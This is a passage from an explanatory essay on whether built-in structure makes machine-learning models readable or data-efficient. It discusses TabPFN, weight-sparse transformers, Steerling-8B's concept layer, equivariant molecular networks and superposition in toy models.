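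During training, the network receives some of a table's rows with their outcomes and predicts the outcomes of the rest. Gradient descent reduces its errors, and the process repeats with new tables. According to *TabClustPFN* (2026), an earlier version trained on about 130 million tables. TabPFN-3 trained on more than 8 trillion tokens.

The user gives TabPFN-3 a table of rows with known outcomes and a new row to predict. The network compresses each row into a list of numbers, which 24 further layers adjust by comparing the rows. For classification, the last step averages the known outcomes, giving more weight to rows whose lists resemble the new row's. If past defaulters receive 80% of the weight, the predicted risk of default is 80%. That average is easy to follow, but the layers that determine which rows count as similar contain most of the network's 53 million parameters.

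### Why a few rows can be enough

Statisticians use the word *prior* for a set of processes that might have generated the data, together with how likely each one is before anyone sees the data. TabPFN's prior is the program that makes its training tables. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) gives the prediction that the network learns to approximate:

p(y\* | x\*, D) = ∫ p(y\* | x\*, φ) p(φ | D) dφ

Here D is the table with known outcomes, x\* is the new row, y\* is its outcome, and φ is one process that might have generated the table. The formula averages the predictions of all the processes, weighting each by its probability given D.

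Suppose the prior contained only two processes, both equally likely. Under one, 20% of applicants with late payments default, and under the other, 60% do. The table has five such applicants, three of whom defaulted. That outcome is nearly seven times as likely under the second process, so the second process gets 87% of the weight and the predicted risk is about 55%. Five rows are informative here because the prior leaves only two processes to choose between.

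The real prior contains too many processes for anyone to calculate the integral exactly. Like any built-in assumption, the prior may also fit the data poorly. According to *Seldon TFM family*, such a network works well on a real table to the extent that the table resembles those drawn from the prior.

### Results on small tables

TabArena is a public benchmark for prediction from tabular data. The results below cover its 36 smaller datasets, which have between 500 and 10,000 training rows. The Elo rating reflects how often a method beats the others, and a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. "Room for improvement" is the percentage by which the best method's error on each dataset is lower than the given method's, averaged across datasets.

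| Method | Elo | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3, default settings | 1,638 | 8.1% |
| LightGBM | 1,392 | 15.5% |
| CatBoost | 1,362 | 15.6% |
| XGBoost | 1,326 | 16.5% |

The other three methods are tree ensembles, with settings tuned to each dataset and several versions combined. Given its lead, TabPFN-3 should beat LightGBM about 80% of the time.

That comparison includes no linear models, but *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports results for them on BeyondArena, a collection of 142 datasets, 80 of which have fewer than 10,000 rows. TabPFN-3 leads tuned linear models by 284 Elo points on classification tasks, which means it should beat them about 84% of the time. On tasks with numerical outcomes, it leads by 443 points and should win about 93% of the time.

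The advantage extends to tables with very few rows. TabPFN-3 had the best average score on six mostly biomedical classification datasets with 102 to 322 rows and thousands of columns. *TabPFN* (2025), an explanation for statisticians, reports that the network sometimes beats LASSO, a linear method that drops unhelpful variables, even when LASSO's assumptions are correct.

These tests compare accuracy on equal amounts of data, so they measure sample efficiency in the looser sense that experimenters use. At the end of October 2026, TabPFN-3 ranked twelfth of 99 methods on TabArena, and the eleven above it, including its successor, were all pretrained networks of the same general kind. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that tuned ordinary networks still do best on large tables and on tables where the test rows come from a later period or a new group, such as another hospital.

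### What the explanation tools explain

TabPFN-3 works with software that computes Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the columns. Suppose the predicted risk of default is 20% with every column hidden, 35% with only late payments visible, 25% with only income visible, and 50% with both visible. Revealing late payments adds 15 points if it happens first and 25 if it happens second, so its Shapley value is the average, 20 points. Income gets 10 points by the same method, and the two values add up to the whole rise from 20% to 50%.

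With 20 columns there are about a million combinations to try, so the software samples them. TabPFN-3 can explain a prediction in about a second, even on a table of 200,000 rows and 500 columns. But Shapley values are a post hoc explanation, because they depend only on the network's outputs. Any model that gave the same four predictions in the example would get the same values, however it arrived at those predictions.

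Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026) studied the internal computations of an earlier version, TabPFN v2, in *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*. They gave it tables in which the outcome was a × b + c, then trained a probe, a simple linear formula, to recover a × b from the network's internal numbers. The probe succeeded in the middle layers, which suggests that the network computes the product before the sum.

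Other probes tested for the coefficients of a linear formula. They succeeded when one large table combined many formulas, but failed when each formula had a separate table. Finding a coefficient's location in one case therefore doesn't show where to look in the next. Gupta and colleagues suspect that even the successful probes were detecting which formula was in use instead of reading its coefficients. In June 2026, *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* still described understanding of the network's mechanism as lagging behind its abilities.

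### Few-shot prompting

Large language models can also pick up a task from a few examples. A prompt might contain three customer complaints, each with the department that handled it, followed by a fourth with no department listed. The model names a department for the fourth without any change to its weights. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) notes that researchers use the term in-context learning for both this and what TabPFN does.

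Three complaints are far too few to train a network from scratch, but current models often need no examples, as Stein and colleagues' results on CLEVR showed. But prompting isn't always the best method. *TabICLv2* (2026) reports that language models given tables as text do worse than networks built for tables once there is enough training data.

The same examples in a prompt can also lead to either an opaque model or a readable one. When a user asks a language model for an answer, the computation behind it stays hidden inside the network. The user can instead ask for readable rules, as Eiter and colleagues did for CLEVR, although the network that writes them is still opaque.

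### Where the data went

TabPFN can learn from a few hundred rows because it already contains a lot of other information. A fair comparison of models' data needs has to count examples of the task itself, knowledge that designers wrote in, and earlier training on other data.

| Model | Examples of this task | Designers' knowledge | Earlier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN on a new table | The rows with known outcomes | The program that makes artificial tables | Around 130 million artificial tables, for one version |
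| Gymnasium's hand-written lander program | None | The whole rule, including its numbers | None |
| Structured lander policy with a graph by GPT-4o | Five or ten demonstrations | A description of the strategy in words | The data that trained GPT-4o |

For TabPFN, the last two columns overlap. Artificial tables contain no observations of the world, so anything the network learns from them about real tables must come from the program that made them. When TabPFN-2.5 did poorly on rapidly oscillating patterns, for instance, its developers added better wave-shaped functions to the program. Cheng and colleagues gained 228 Elo points on numerical outcomes just by improving the artificial tables for a similar network. Real data still influences these networks indirectly, because developers learn from users and benchmarks where their networks do badly.

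Human knowledge reduced TabPFN's need for task examples but didn't make the network readable, so TabPFN supports half of the argument for built-in structure. The knowledge is about how tables in general come about, not about late payments or income. Programmers can read the code that generates the tables, but training turns the code's regularities into millions of unnamed weights.

In the structured lander policy, by contrast, "target heading" is still a line in the finished program. GPT-4o's training was no more readable than TabPFN's, but Zhu and colleagues asked it to write a graph of named variables. Of the three sources, only knowledge stated in human terms could plausibly make a model readable, and only if those terms remain in the finished model. Examples supply values to fit and earlier training supplies weights, but neither gives a person words for what the model computes.

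### Does TabPFN refute Rudin?

Rudin holds that complicated models, including neural networks, gain little over simple ones on noisy tabular data. That was a reasonable conclusion from the evidence on networks that learn from one table at a time. Cheng and colleagues write that neural networks have only recently matched tree ensembles on tabular data. Pretrained networks have since clearly outperformed them on the standard benchmarks.

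Additive models, which Rudin counts as simple, also perform worse than the tree ensembles that TabPFN-3 beats. *TabArena* (2025) includes an additive model called the explainable boosting machine. Even after tuning, its Elo rating was 1,292, against 1,532 for LightGBM, a tree ensemble, and its average room for improvement was 14.4%, against 8.3%. A 14.4% improvement would reduce an error of 0.20 to about 0.17.

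Rudin's side can fairly reply that Elo ratings count a narrow win the same as a large one, and that the average margins can be small. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports an average score of 0.854 for TabPFN and 0.828 for XGBoost across 49 classification datasets. Padding the data with noise lowered both scores slightly and left a gap of 0.024.

The benchmarks also include problems outside Rudin's claim. Some of TabArena's tasks involve predicting numerical outcomes, such as the strength of concrete or the noise of an aerofoil, that depend mostly on measured physical quantities. TabPFN-3 leads the best tree ensemble on TabArena by 314 Elo points for numerical outcomes and 224 for classification. Its lead over linear models on BeyondArena is also larger for numerical outcomes. This fits Rudin's distinction, though the two kinds of task also differ in other ways.

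Linear models are the only readable methods among the 41 in BeyondArena, so its results don't cover carefully optimised trees or scorecards. The average ranks also obscure some of the linear models' successes. On the classification tasks, linear models have a similar average rank to random forests but do much better on a measure that rewards high placings, so they must come near the top on some datasets.

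In the benchmarks, complicated networks sometimes do better than readable models on tabular data, but the gain may still often be small when outcomes are noisy. A lender with noisy data may therefore lose little or nothing by using a readable model, but it can no longer assume so without testing that model against a pretrained network.

### Examples of all four combinations

In the table below, "low" and "high" describe a method's data needs relative to a rival's on the same task. The rule learner SLIPPER is a modest example of high needs, since it took somewhere between 100 and 250 examples to match what CLIPPER achieved with 100. Large networks trained on vast amounts of data and then made readable would be a stronger example.

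| | Low data needs | High data needs |
|---|---|---|
| **Readable** | Structured lander policy: 89% successful landings after ten demonstrations, with a clear lead over a network 25 times larger | SLIPPER's weighted rules: average error of 26.2% with 100 examples and 21.3% with 2,000 |
| **Opaque** | TabPFN-3: should beat tuned LightGBM about 80% of the time on tables with 500 to 10,000 training rows | MAC on CLEVR: 67.3% accuracy with a tenth of the images and 98.9% with all of them, while NS-CL reached 98.9% with a tenth |

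## The case for making large, data-hungry models readable

SLIPPER used 2,000 examples, while a large language model trains on trillions of tokens. Nobody can write down in advance the rules such a model will need, so an expert can't draw a readable graph for it. Researchers can instead analyze a finished network, or constrain training so that the network is easier to read. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, lists several such constraints under interpretability by design. *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws*, a post by Guide Labs, a company that builds language models this way, describes interpretability as part of training instead of an analysis done afterwards. On this view, a model can be readable however much data it needs, provided that its developers accept the drawbacks of the constraint.

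### Forcing most weights to zero

Superposition is suspected to be part of why ordinary networks are hard to read. A network may need to represent far more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron helps represent several concepts and each concept is spread over many neurons. A single neuron then responds to a mixture of inputs that doesn't match any human idea.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to prevent this by removing most of the connections. They trained transformers similar in design to GPT-2 on Python code written by two of the company's larger models. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept over the first half of training. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a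 thousand is nonzero. An ordinary network, in which nearly every weight is in use, is called dense.

With so few connections, each neuron can receive signals from only a few places and send them to only a few others. Spreading a concept over many units uses up connections that the network needs elsewhere, so training tends to give each concept its own small group of units. The limit on connections encodes no knowledge of Python or any other task, whereas the arrows in Zhu's driving policies came from a person's account of how to drive.

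### How to find a circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. In one, the text begins with a single or double quotation mark, and the model has to close it with the same kind.

To find the circuit for a task, the researchers attach a switch to every node, meaning every neuron and every channel through which the network's parts exchange signals. Turning a node off freezes it at its average value over the training text, so it no longer carries information about the current input. A separate round of training then adjusts the switches, with a penalty for mistakes on the task and another for each node left on. This training aims to find the smallest set of nodes that reaches a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right token a probability of about 86%. Those nodes and the connections between them are the circuit.

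The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. A second neuron gives a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one. Later in the network, an attention head (a component that copies information from one position in the text to another) uses the first neuron to locate the mark. It then copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where that value determines the closing mark. A person can work through this by hand, so the circuit meets Lipton's standard of simulatability even though the whole network does not.

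The circuits in a sparse model were, on average across the tasks, about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with similar training loss. When Gao and colleagues froze only the nodes in one of the sparse model's circuits and left the rest of the network running, performance on the task collapsed, so the rest of the network could not adequately replace the circuit.

Freezing nodes at their averages is a fairly lenient test. A stricter test replaces each supposedly irrelevant value with values from other inputs, and swaps values that are supposed to mean the same thing. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not fully pass this stricter test.

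Better evidence of understanding comes from a circuit that decides whether to close one bracket or two at the end of a list. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far and treats a high average as a sign of a list within a list. Two open brackets would average 0.2 among 10 tokens, but only 0.05 among 40. Someone who understands the circuit would therefore expect the model to mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The complete model does make this mistake, and so do dense models of similar ability.

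Gao and colleagues chose three circuits to interpret by hand because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. Six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and they think the circuit would be hard to trace without already knowing the task. In more complicated circuits, some concepts are still spread over several nodes that also have other functions.

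### Size, data and cost

If the total number of weights stays the same, allowing fewer of them to be nonzero gives smaller circuits but a less capable model. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights was both more capable and easier to read, because its connections were spread among more units.

This result counts against the idea that readability comes from a small model class. The wider network has the larger class, since it can represent everything the narrower one can and more, yet training it produced models with smaller circuits.

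By contrast, training on more text with this method lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger and so harder to read. It did not improve the overall balance between capability and readability. Training on less text can keep the circuits smaller, but it also leaves the model less capable.

The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Modern AI chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form blocks. On one widely used chip, the Nvidia H100, the circuits for multiplying blocks perform about 989 trillion operations per second, while all the other circuits together perform about 60 trillion. Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues think that sparse networks of this kind are unlikely ever to be as efficient as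 dense ones. They also found it difficult to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, far below the billions in a useful language model.

They therefore suggest using sparse models to study dense ones. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense model, together with "bridges" that translate between the two models' internal values at each layer. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close with a single quotation mark. The same procedure had a weaker effect on a second task.

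### Can single weights be explained?

A circuit shows which weights matter for one chosen task, but a weight may do something else in other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether a short description can predict when a single weight matters across all the text a model handles.

The method sets one weight to zero and records the positions where the model's predictions change most. A language model reads the text at those positions and writes up to 100 candidate descriptions as short computer functions, such as "the previous token is a quotation mark and this one is a word". Restoring the weight only where a description applies must undo at least 75% of the increase in loss caused by removing it. If removing the weight raises the loss by 0.0010, for example, at most 0.00025 of that increase may remain.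 Restoring the weight only where the description does not apply must undo no more than 25% of the increase. The description must also apply to at most half of all positions, because otherwise one that applied everywhere would pass.

The table shows the percentage of sampled nonzero weights that passed. The strictest test requires a good average score over ten more samples of text, with scores consistent enough to rule out luck.

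| Model | Text used to write the description | New text | Strictest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model, trained on Python | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model trained on general text | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models make the fairest comparison because they share a design and a training set. The sparse one's success rate on the strictest test is about six times the dense one's. Among the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models, about a quarter passed. (The abstract gives a wider range of 12 to 31% for sparse models.) But 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model failed the strictest test, and even the weights that pass are only partly explained, because the descriptions cover when a weight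 matters but not what it contributes there.

### Steerling-8B and its named concepts

Guide Labs accepts a weaker kind of readability in exchange for a much larger model. Its Steerling-8B, released in February 2026, has 8 billion parameters. Most of it is a dense transformer, which turns the text around each position into a long list of numbers. In an ordinary language model, a final layer converts that list into a score for every possible token, and a higher score makes a token more likely. Steerling-8B has an extra layer just before this step. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the company's technical report, describe how it splits the list into three parts:

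list of numbers = named concepts + discovered concepts + remainder

Each concept has a direction, which is a fixed list of numbers, and a strength between 0 and 1 that depends on the text. The layer multiplies each direction by its strength and adds the results. Because the final layer is linear, each token's score is also a sum of contributions. If the token "court" has a score of 8, for example, named concepts might contribute 4 (3 from "contract law" and 1 from "appeals"), discovered concepts 3, and the remainder 1.

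Steerling-8B has 33,732 named concepts and three times as many discovered ones, whose meanings nobody specified in advance. To get the names, Guide Labs had a language model attach about 500 million tags to 44 million short passages. Software grouped similar tags, the language model named each group, and further rounds merged near-duplicates. A smaller network then labelled the roughly 11 billion passages in the training text. Steerling-8B is trained to predict these labels as well as the missing words.

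The names seem reasonable on the whole. Nine people looked at the words most closely associated with each of 100 concepts. They found a recognisable idea in 55% of their responses and mostly noise in 17%. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, the machine-written names scored 3.98 out of 5 for fit, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people.

These concepts are more like a library's subject index than the task structure in a driving policy. They supply a vocabulary but no rules for using it. A user can see that "contract law" raised the score of "court", but not why "contract law" was active, because the dense transformer beneath the concept layer computed that. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim that people can understand the whole model. They tried removing the remainder so that every prediction would go entirely through the concepts, but the model lost so much capability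 that they kept the remainder.

### Does the concept layer save data?

Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), states that the model, trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, performs within range of others trained on 2 to 7 times more data. According to the technical report, it comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation.

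To find out whether the concept layer is responsible, researchers would need to train two models of the same size on the same text with the same settings, one with the layer and one without. Repeating this with several amounts of text would show how many more tokens the plain model needs to reach the same performance. They would also have to account for the concept labels, which give Steerling-8B information that a plain model doesn't receive. Those labels came from other language models that had their own enormous training sets.

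Madsen and colleagues ran something close to this test on small models. They trained two kinds of transformer, each with and without the concept layer. One kind predicts the next token, and the other, like Steerling-8B, fills in hidden tokens. They used the same text source and training method throughout and varied the computation a thousandfold. The versions being compared used roughly equal computation, with slightly more for those with concepts, but not necessarily the same number of tokens. At the smallest size, the concept layer made up about 89% of the parameters, compared with 4% in Steerling-8B.

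Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* concludes that the layer imposes a small penalty that does not grow with scale, which it calls a "fixed tax". That is good news for anyone who wants readable models, but it is still a penalty. The loss of the versions with concepts fell faster as computation increased. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the fixed-size concept library overloading the smallest models, so it may not point to an eventual advantage.

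At full size, Guide Labs compares Steerling-8B with other developers' models, which differ from it in training text, design and methods. Better training text could explain much of the result. Guide Labs chose its main dataset because it gave the best performance among public collections of about a trillion tokens. Nearly half of that dataset consists of questions and answers that a language model wrote from web pages.

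Extra computation also brings smaller gains than a figure like "16 times" suggests. In the company's own measurements of ordinary next-token models, loss is proportional to computation raised to the power −0.06. Doubling the computation therefore lowers the loss by about 4%, and using 16 times as much lowers it by about 15%. A plain model trained with as much computation as Steerling-8B might also have come fairly close to the rivals that used more, although loss and benchmark scores are different measures. The company's statement about data can therefore be true even if the concept layer did not reduce the amount of data needed.

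### Do concepts become clearer with scale?

Guide Labs also claims its models become easier to understand as they grow. Madsen and colleagues measured four things in the small models: how well a model predicts the concept labels, how little its named and discovered concepts overlap, what share of each token's score comes from concepts, and how well the tokens a concept favours match its name. A language model rated the last from 1 to 5. All four improved with more computation in both kinds of transformer.

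Model size and the amount of training text had different effects. Larger models were better at predicting labels and keeping the concepts apart, while more text mainly improved the match between names and tokens. In Gao and colleagues' sparse models, more text made the circuits larger. The two findings about text are compatible, since a concept can acquire a clearer name while the computation behind it becomes more complicated. Together, they show that more data doesn't simply make models more or less readable.

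Steerling-8B came close to the predictions from the small models on three of the measures. Its average error in predicting labels was about 0.002, as predicted. Concepts supplied 87.6% of the token scores, against a predicted 91.5%, and the match between names and tokens scored 3.77, against a predicted 3.87. The overlap between named and discovered concepts was smaller than predicted.

The main training run was less orderly. The match between names and tokens rose to nearly 4 in the first third and then slipped, and the overlap between named and discovered concepts increased sharply in the last third. Madsen and colleagues blame their training schedule, which by then hid most of the text from the model and made it rely more on its own predictions of the concepts. If they are right, a better schedule would fix the problem, but the run shows that training on more text does not automatically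 make concepts clearer.

Some of the figures are also less impressive than they look. The 87.6% includes discovered concepts, which have no names until somebody studies them. Nearly all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any given passage, so even a poor model can have a low error in predicting labels. If eight are present, a model that ignored the passage and gave every concept the same small probability would have an average error of about 0.0022, close to the reported 0.002. All four measurements concern the concept layer, so they don't show whether the transformer beneath it becomes any easier to read.

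### Do the named concepts affect the output?

An online forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that rewarding a model for matching concept labels could make it look interpretable even if the concepts have no effect on its decisions. For example, the model might be rewarded for activating "contract law" in every passage about contracts, yet predict that the next word is "court" without using that concept.

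Guide Labs can reply that the concepts are part of the sum that produces each score. But the remainder is whatever the concepts leave over, so the sum comes out right even if the concepts are meaningless. A score of 8 could be 0.1 from named concepts, 0.2 from discovered ones and 7.7 from the remainder. To discourage reliance on the remainder, Guide Labs randomly removes it during training. Part of the time, it also replaces the model's predicted concepts with the correct labels, which is meant to limit leakage, where a concept carries information beyond what its name describes.

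A more direct reply is to intervene on a concept and measure the effect. Madsen and colleagues did this with 72 randomly chosen concepts near the end of the main training run. They added a concept's direction to the transformer's internal numbers while it wrote 128 tokens. A language model then scored the text from 0 to 2 for the concept's presence and for quality, and the two scores were combined using a harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low. For comparison, they also put the concept's name and description in the prompt.

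| Method | Concept present | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Concept's direction added | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |

Adding a concept's direction brought the concept into the text slightly more strongly than asking for it did, so on average the named directions can clearly affect the output. But the text was worse, and about a third of the concepts, mostly less common ones, never became active no matter how strongly the researchers added the direction. Madsen and colleagues explain that the model had not yet been trained with such interventions. The final 150 billion tokens of training included a phase devoted to them, so these scores describe the model before that phase.

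The experiment answers only part of the objection. It shows that pushing the model towards "contract law" can make it write about contracts, but researchers can often do the same to an opaque model with a direction they extract after training. It doesn't show whether "contract law" led the model to write "court" in ordinary use. To test that, researchers would have to take text the model wrote without any intervention, weaken the concept, and check whether the score of "court" falls by the 3 points that the concept layer attributes to "contract law".

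## Does built-in structure still pay when data are plentiful?

Making large general networks readable matters most if models with built-in knowledge eventually fall behind them. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued that they usually do. He observed that over 70 years of AI research, researchers have kept building their own knowledge into their systems, and that this always helps at first. Later, progress levels off and the built-in knowledge may even get in the way. The breakthrough then comes from general methods, mainly search and learning, that improve with more computation.

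The explanation is mostly economic. The price of computation has fallen exponentially for decades, but researchers tend to design for the computers they have, and on a fixed computer, using human knowledge is one of the few ways to get better results. In Sutton's first example, chess, most researchers had relied on human understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search. Sutton gives similar accounts of Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

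General methods won in all of these fields, and all of them had huge numbers of games, recordings or images to learn from. Cheaper computation does not give a hospital more patients with a rare disease. The essay is also about performance and doesn't discuss whether people can understand the resulting models.

Symmetries are a useful test of Sutton's argument because he lists them among the things that researchers should not build in. Unlike a chess maxim, which is a rule of thumb, it is a fact that the laws of physics are the same in every direction. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (Creed, Rein and colleagues, 2026) describes a reply to Sutton along these lines, sometimes called the "Bittersweet Lesson", which holds that built-in assumptions remain essential where they are true of the world.

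### Building in a rotation

Suppose a network predicts the force on an atom, and for one molecule the correct answer is 2 units to the right, or (2, 0). If someone gives the whole molecule a quarter turn anticlockwise, the correct answer becomes 2 units upwards, or (0, 2). A network is *equivariant* if its output always turns with its input in this way:

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

Here x is the input, f is the network and g is any rotation. An equivariant network that gets the first case right must also get the second right. An ordinary network might output (0.3, 1.7) and has to learn from examples that the direction a molecule faces makes no difference. Equivariance removes inconsistent functions from the model class but keeps the true one, so in principle it lowers estimation error without adding approximation error.

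Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) tested whether this advantage lasts in *Does equivariance matter at scale?* They trained networks on simulations of objects falling and colliding. Given the objects' positions at two moments, each network predicted their positions at the next. One network was a standard transformer, and the other followed the same general design but was equivariant to rotations, shifts and reflections.

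In the first experiment, data were practically unlimited and computation ranged from 10^16 to 10^19 operations. The equivariant network's error was about half the standard network's at every compute budget. In the fitted curves, the standard network's error was 2.3 times the equivariant network's at the smallest budget and 1.8 times at the largest, but the slopes are too uncertain to show whether the gap is closing. The largest language models of the time used about a million times as much computation as the largest run here.

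The second experiment fixed the amount of computation and varied the number of distinct examples by a factor of 100,000. The equivariant network's lead grew as data became scarcer. But the lead vanished when Brehmer and colleagues showed the standard network randomly rotated, shifted and reflected copies of its examples over thousands of passes. This data augmentation still depends on human knowledge, since somebody has to know that rotation doesn't matter, but it puts that knowledge into the data instead of the network.

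The comparison also uses a theoretical count of operations. Two networks with the same count could differ by up to a factor of ten in actual training time, and the equivariant one used the hardware less efficiently.

Brehmer and colleagues did not test readability, and equivariance gives little reason to expect it. Someone inspecting the equivariant network will find groups of numbers that rotate with the scene, and can infer that a group represents something geometric, such as a direction. But the design doesn't determine what the direction belongs to or how later layers use it, and the weights are unlabeled, as in any other network. Like TabPFN's artificial tables, a built-in symmetry can save data without making the model readable.

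### Newer results on molecules

Researchers have tested this question mainly on simulated molecules, and their results conflict. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million examples to predict molecules' energies and the forces on their atoms. For each kind, the error was roughly proportional to computation raised to a negative power. The last column below is derived from that power.

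| Network | What it builds in about rotation | Power | Fall in error from 10 times the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Nothing | −0.14 | 28% |
| EGNN | Vectors that turn with the molecule | −0.17 | 33% |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles, which rotation leaves unchanged | −0.26 | 44% |
| eSEN | More detailed directional features | −0.40 | 60% |

If these trends continue, the advantage of built-in symmetry will grow with scale, the reverse of Sutton's prediction. eSEN's lead still widened when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh repeated 1% of the data 100 times and gave the unconstrained network rotated copies. However, every network had to fit on a single graphics processor. The unconstrained network was also a basic design in which atoms exchange messages, because plain transformers proved unstable when the researchers tried to scale them up.

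Qu, Wood and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *A recipe for scalable attention-based MLIPs*, using up to 102 million examples. Their network learns rotational symmetry from data. They added two optional aids, one supplying the angles between atoms and the other the distances, and tested the effect of leaving them out.

| Parameters | Training examples | Change in energy error without the aids | Change in force error without the aids |
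|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 4 million | +20% | +9% |
| 85 million | 4 million | +8% | +10% |
| 35 million | 102 million | +15% | +9% |
| 85 million | 102 million | −4% | +3% |

The aids stopped being worthwhile only when the network was large and the data plentiful. For the smaller network, 25 times as much data barely changed how much they helped. Removing them also made the larger network more than three times as fast, so a small loss of accuracy might be worth accepting. This "prior-light" network still has several physical facts built in, including conservation of energy.

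In *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained a standard transformer with a billion parameters and almost no built-in physical structure. Its inputs were the type and coordinates of each atom, plus the molecule's charge and spin. With the same data and computation as a small version of eSEN, it reached competitive accuracy. When the researchers rotated a molecule, the predicted forces rotated almost exactly with it.

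Building in a true fact can also cause approximation error if enforcing it restricts what the network can represent. Equivariant networks need much more computation as their features capture finer directional detail, so designers usually limit that detail. Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties*, fitted an equivariant design called MACE to electronic quantities in slightly disturbed gold crystals. With a low limit, MACE could not fit the most detailed quantities. It could fit others by combining simpler features, but on new crystals it often did no better than predicting zero. Their unconstrained network has no such limit, and larger versions were more accurate and closer to symmetric.

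Creed and colleagues describe an ongoing debate over whether to build equivariance into a model or have the model learn it. The results conflict partly because the studies made different kinds of comparison. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh compared entirely different designs, while Qu and colleagues removed two aids from a network that was never equivariant. Built-in symmetry clearly helps when data are scarce. When data are plentiful, its value seems to depend on the size of the network it is compared with and on how well each design suits the hardware. Several of these results show that large networks can do well without built-in symmetry, but none shows that an exact symmetry must eventually hold a model back, as Sutton's argument would suggest.

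### A lever with a hidden distance

Symmetry is only one of the facts about a task that can be built into a model. *Exploring the Learning Capabilities of Language Models using LEVERWORLDS* (Wagner, Feder and Abend, 2024) compares methods that start with anywhere from no knowledge of a task to nearly complete knowledge of it. The task is to predict which way a lever will tip when the distance of one object from the pivot is hidden.

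Suppose an object of mass 3 sits 2 units to the left of the pivot, and another of mass 2 sits at an unknown distance d to the right. The turning forces are 6 and 2d, so the lever tips left if d is less than 3. In the simpler of the two main settings, d has a mean of 2.67 and a standard deviation of 1. The lever therefore tips left with a probability of about 63%, and a good model has to give that probability.

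The method with the most built-in knowledge is given the physics and has to learn only how the hidden distance varies. It did almost as well in a more complicated setting, with extra variables, as in a simpler one. A method with no built-in physics keeps a separate tally for every combination of inputs. Wagner and colleagues estimate that it needs about 4,000 examples in a setting like the simpler one and 12.5 million in one like the more complicated one.

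Logistic regression came between these two when it could multiply its inputs. Without multiplication, it failed however much data it had, because turning force is mass times distance. A model with the wrong structure stays limited even with more data, as the speed rule did on hills.

The transformers were 2022 language models with 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters, which Wagner and colleagues trained further on descriptions of levers. They learned the task but needed considerably more examples than logistic regression or the method with the full physics. Larger transformers needed fewer examples than smaller ones, so having more parameters again did not mean needing more data.

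Wagner and colleagues stress that the comparison isn't strict, because the simple methods received a table and the transformers received text. But the results fit the view that correct structure mainly helps a model learn from fewer examples, since the transformers also reached a low error when given enough of them. The full-physics method was still easier to understand, because it learns how one named distance varies. In this task, unlike in the equivariant networks, the structure that reduces the need for data also makes the model easier to understand.

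### What small networks store

Data can also affect how readable a network with no built-in structure is. *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) studies this in toy networks. Each network is trained to compress a long list of numbers, most of them zero, into a few hidden numbers and then rebuild the list. Each position in the list is a feature, like "red" or "has wheels" in a picture.

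Because the network had only two hidden numbers, each feature and each training example can be drawn as an arrow on a flat page. When the network trained on few examples, the arrows for the examples spread out evenly while those for the features looked tangled, because the network was storing individual examples. When it trained on many, the pattern reversed, and a few features each had their own arrow, evenly spaced from the others. As the number of examples increased between these two extremes, error on new data rose before falling again, which is called double descent.

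A forum post about the paper, also titled *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, points out that the network trained on few examples looks messy at first but turns out to be simple and clean when one looks for training examples in it instead of features. But the result is a list of things the network has seen, which is little help in predicting what it will do with something new.

The forum post *More findings on memorization and double descent* reports replicating some of these results. It also describes an extension in which Adam Jermyn repeated some training examples, and the network stored both those examples and general features. The split between the two regimes is therefore less clean when data contain duplicates, as text from the internet does. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) returned to the middle regime, but its researchers asked readers to treat their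 updates as preliminary.

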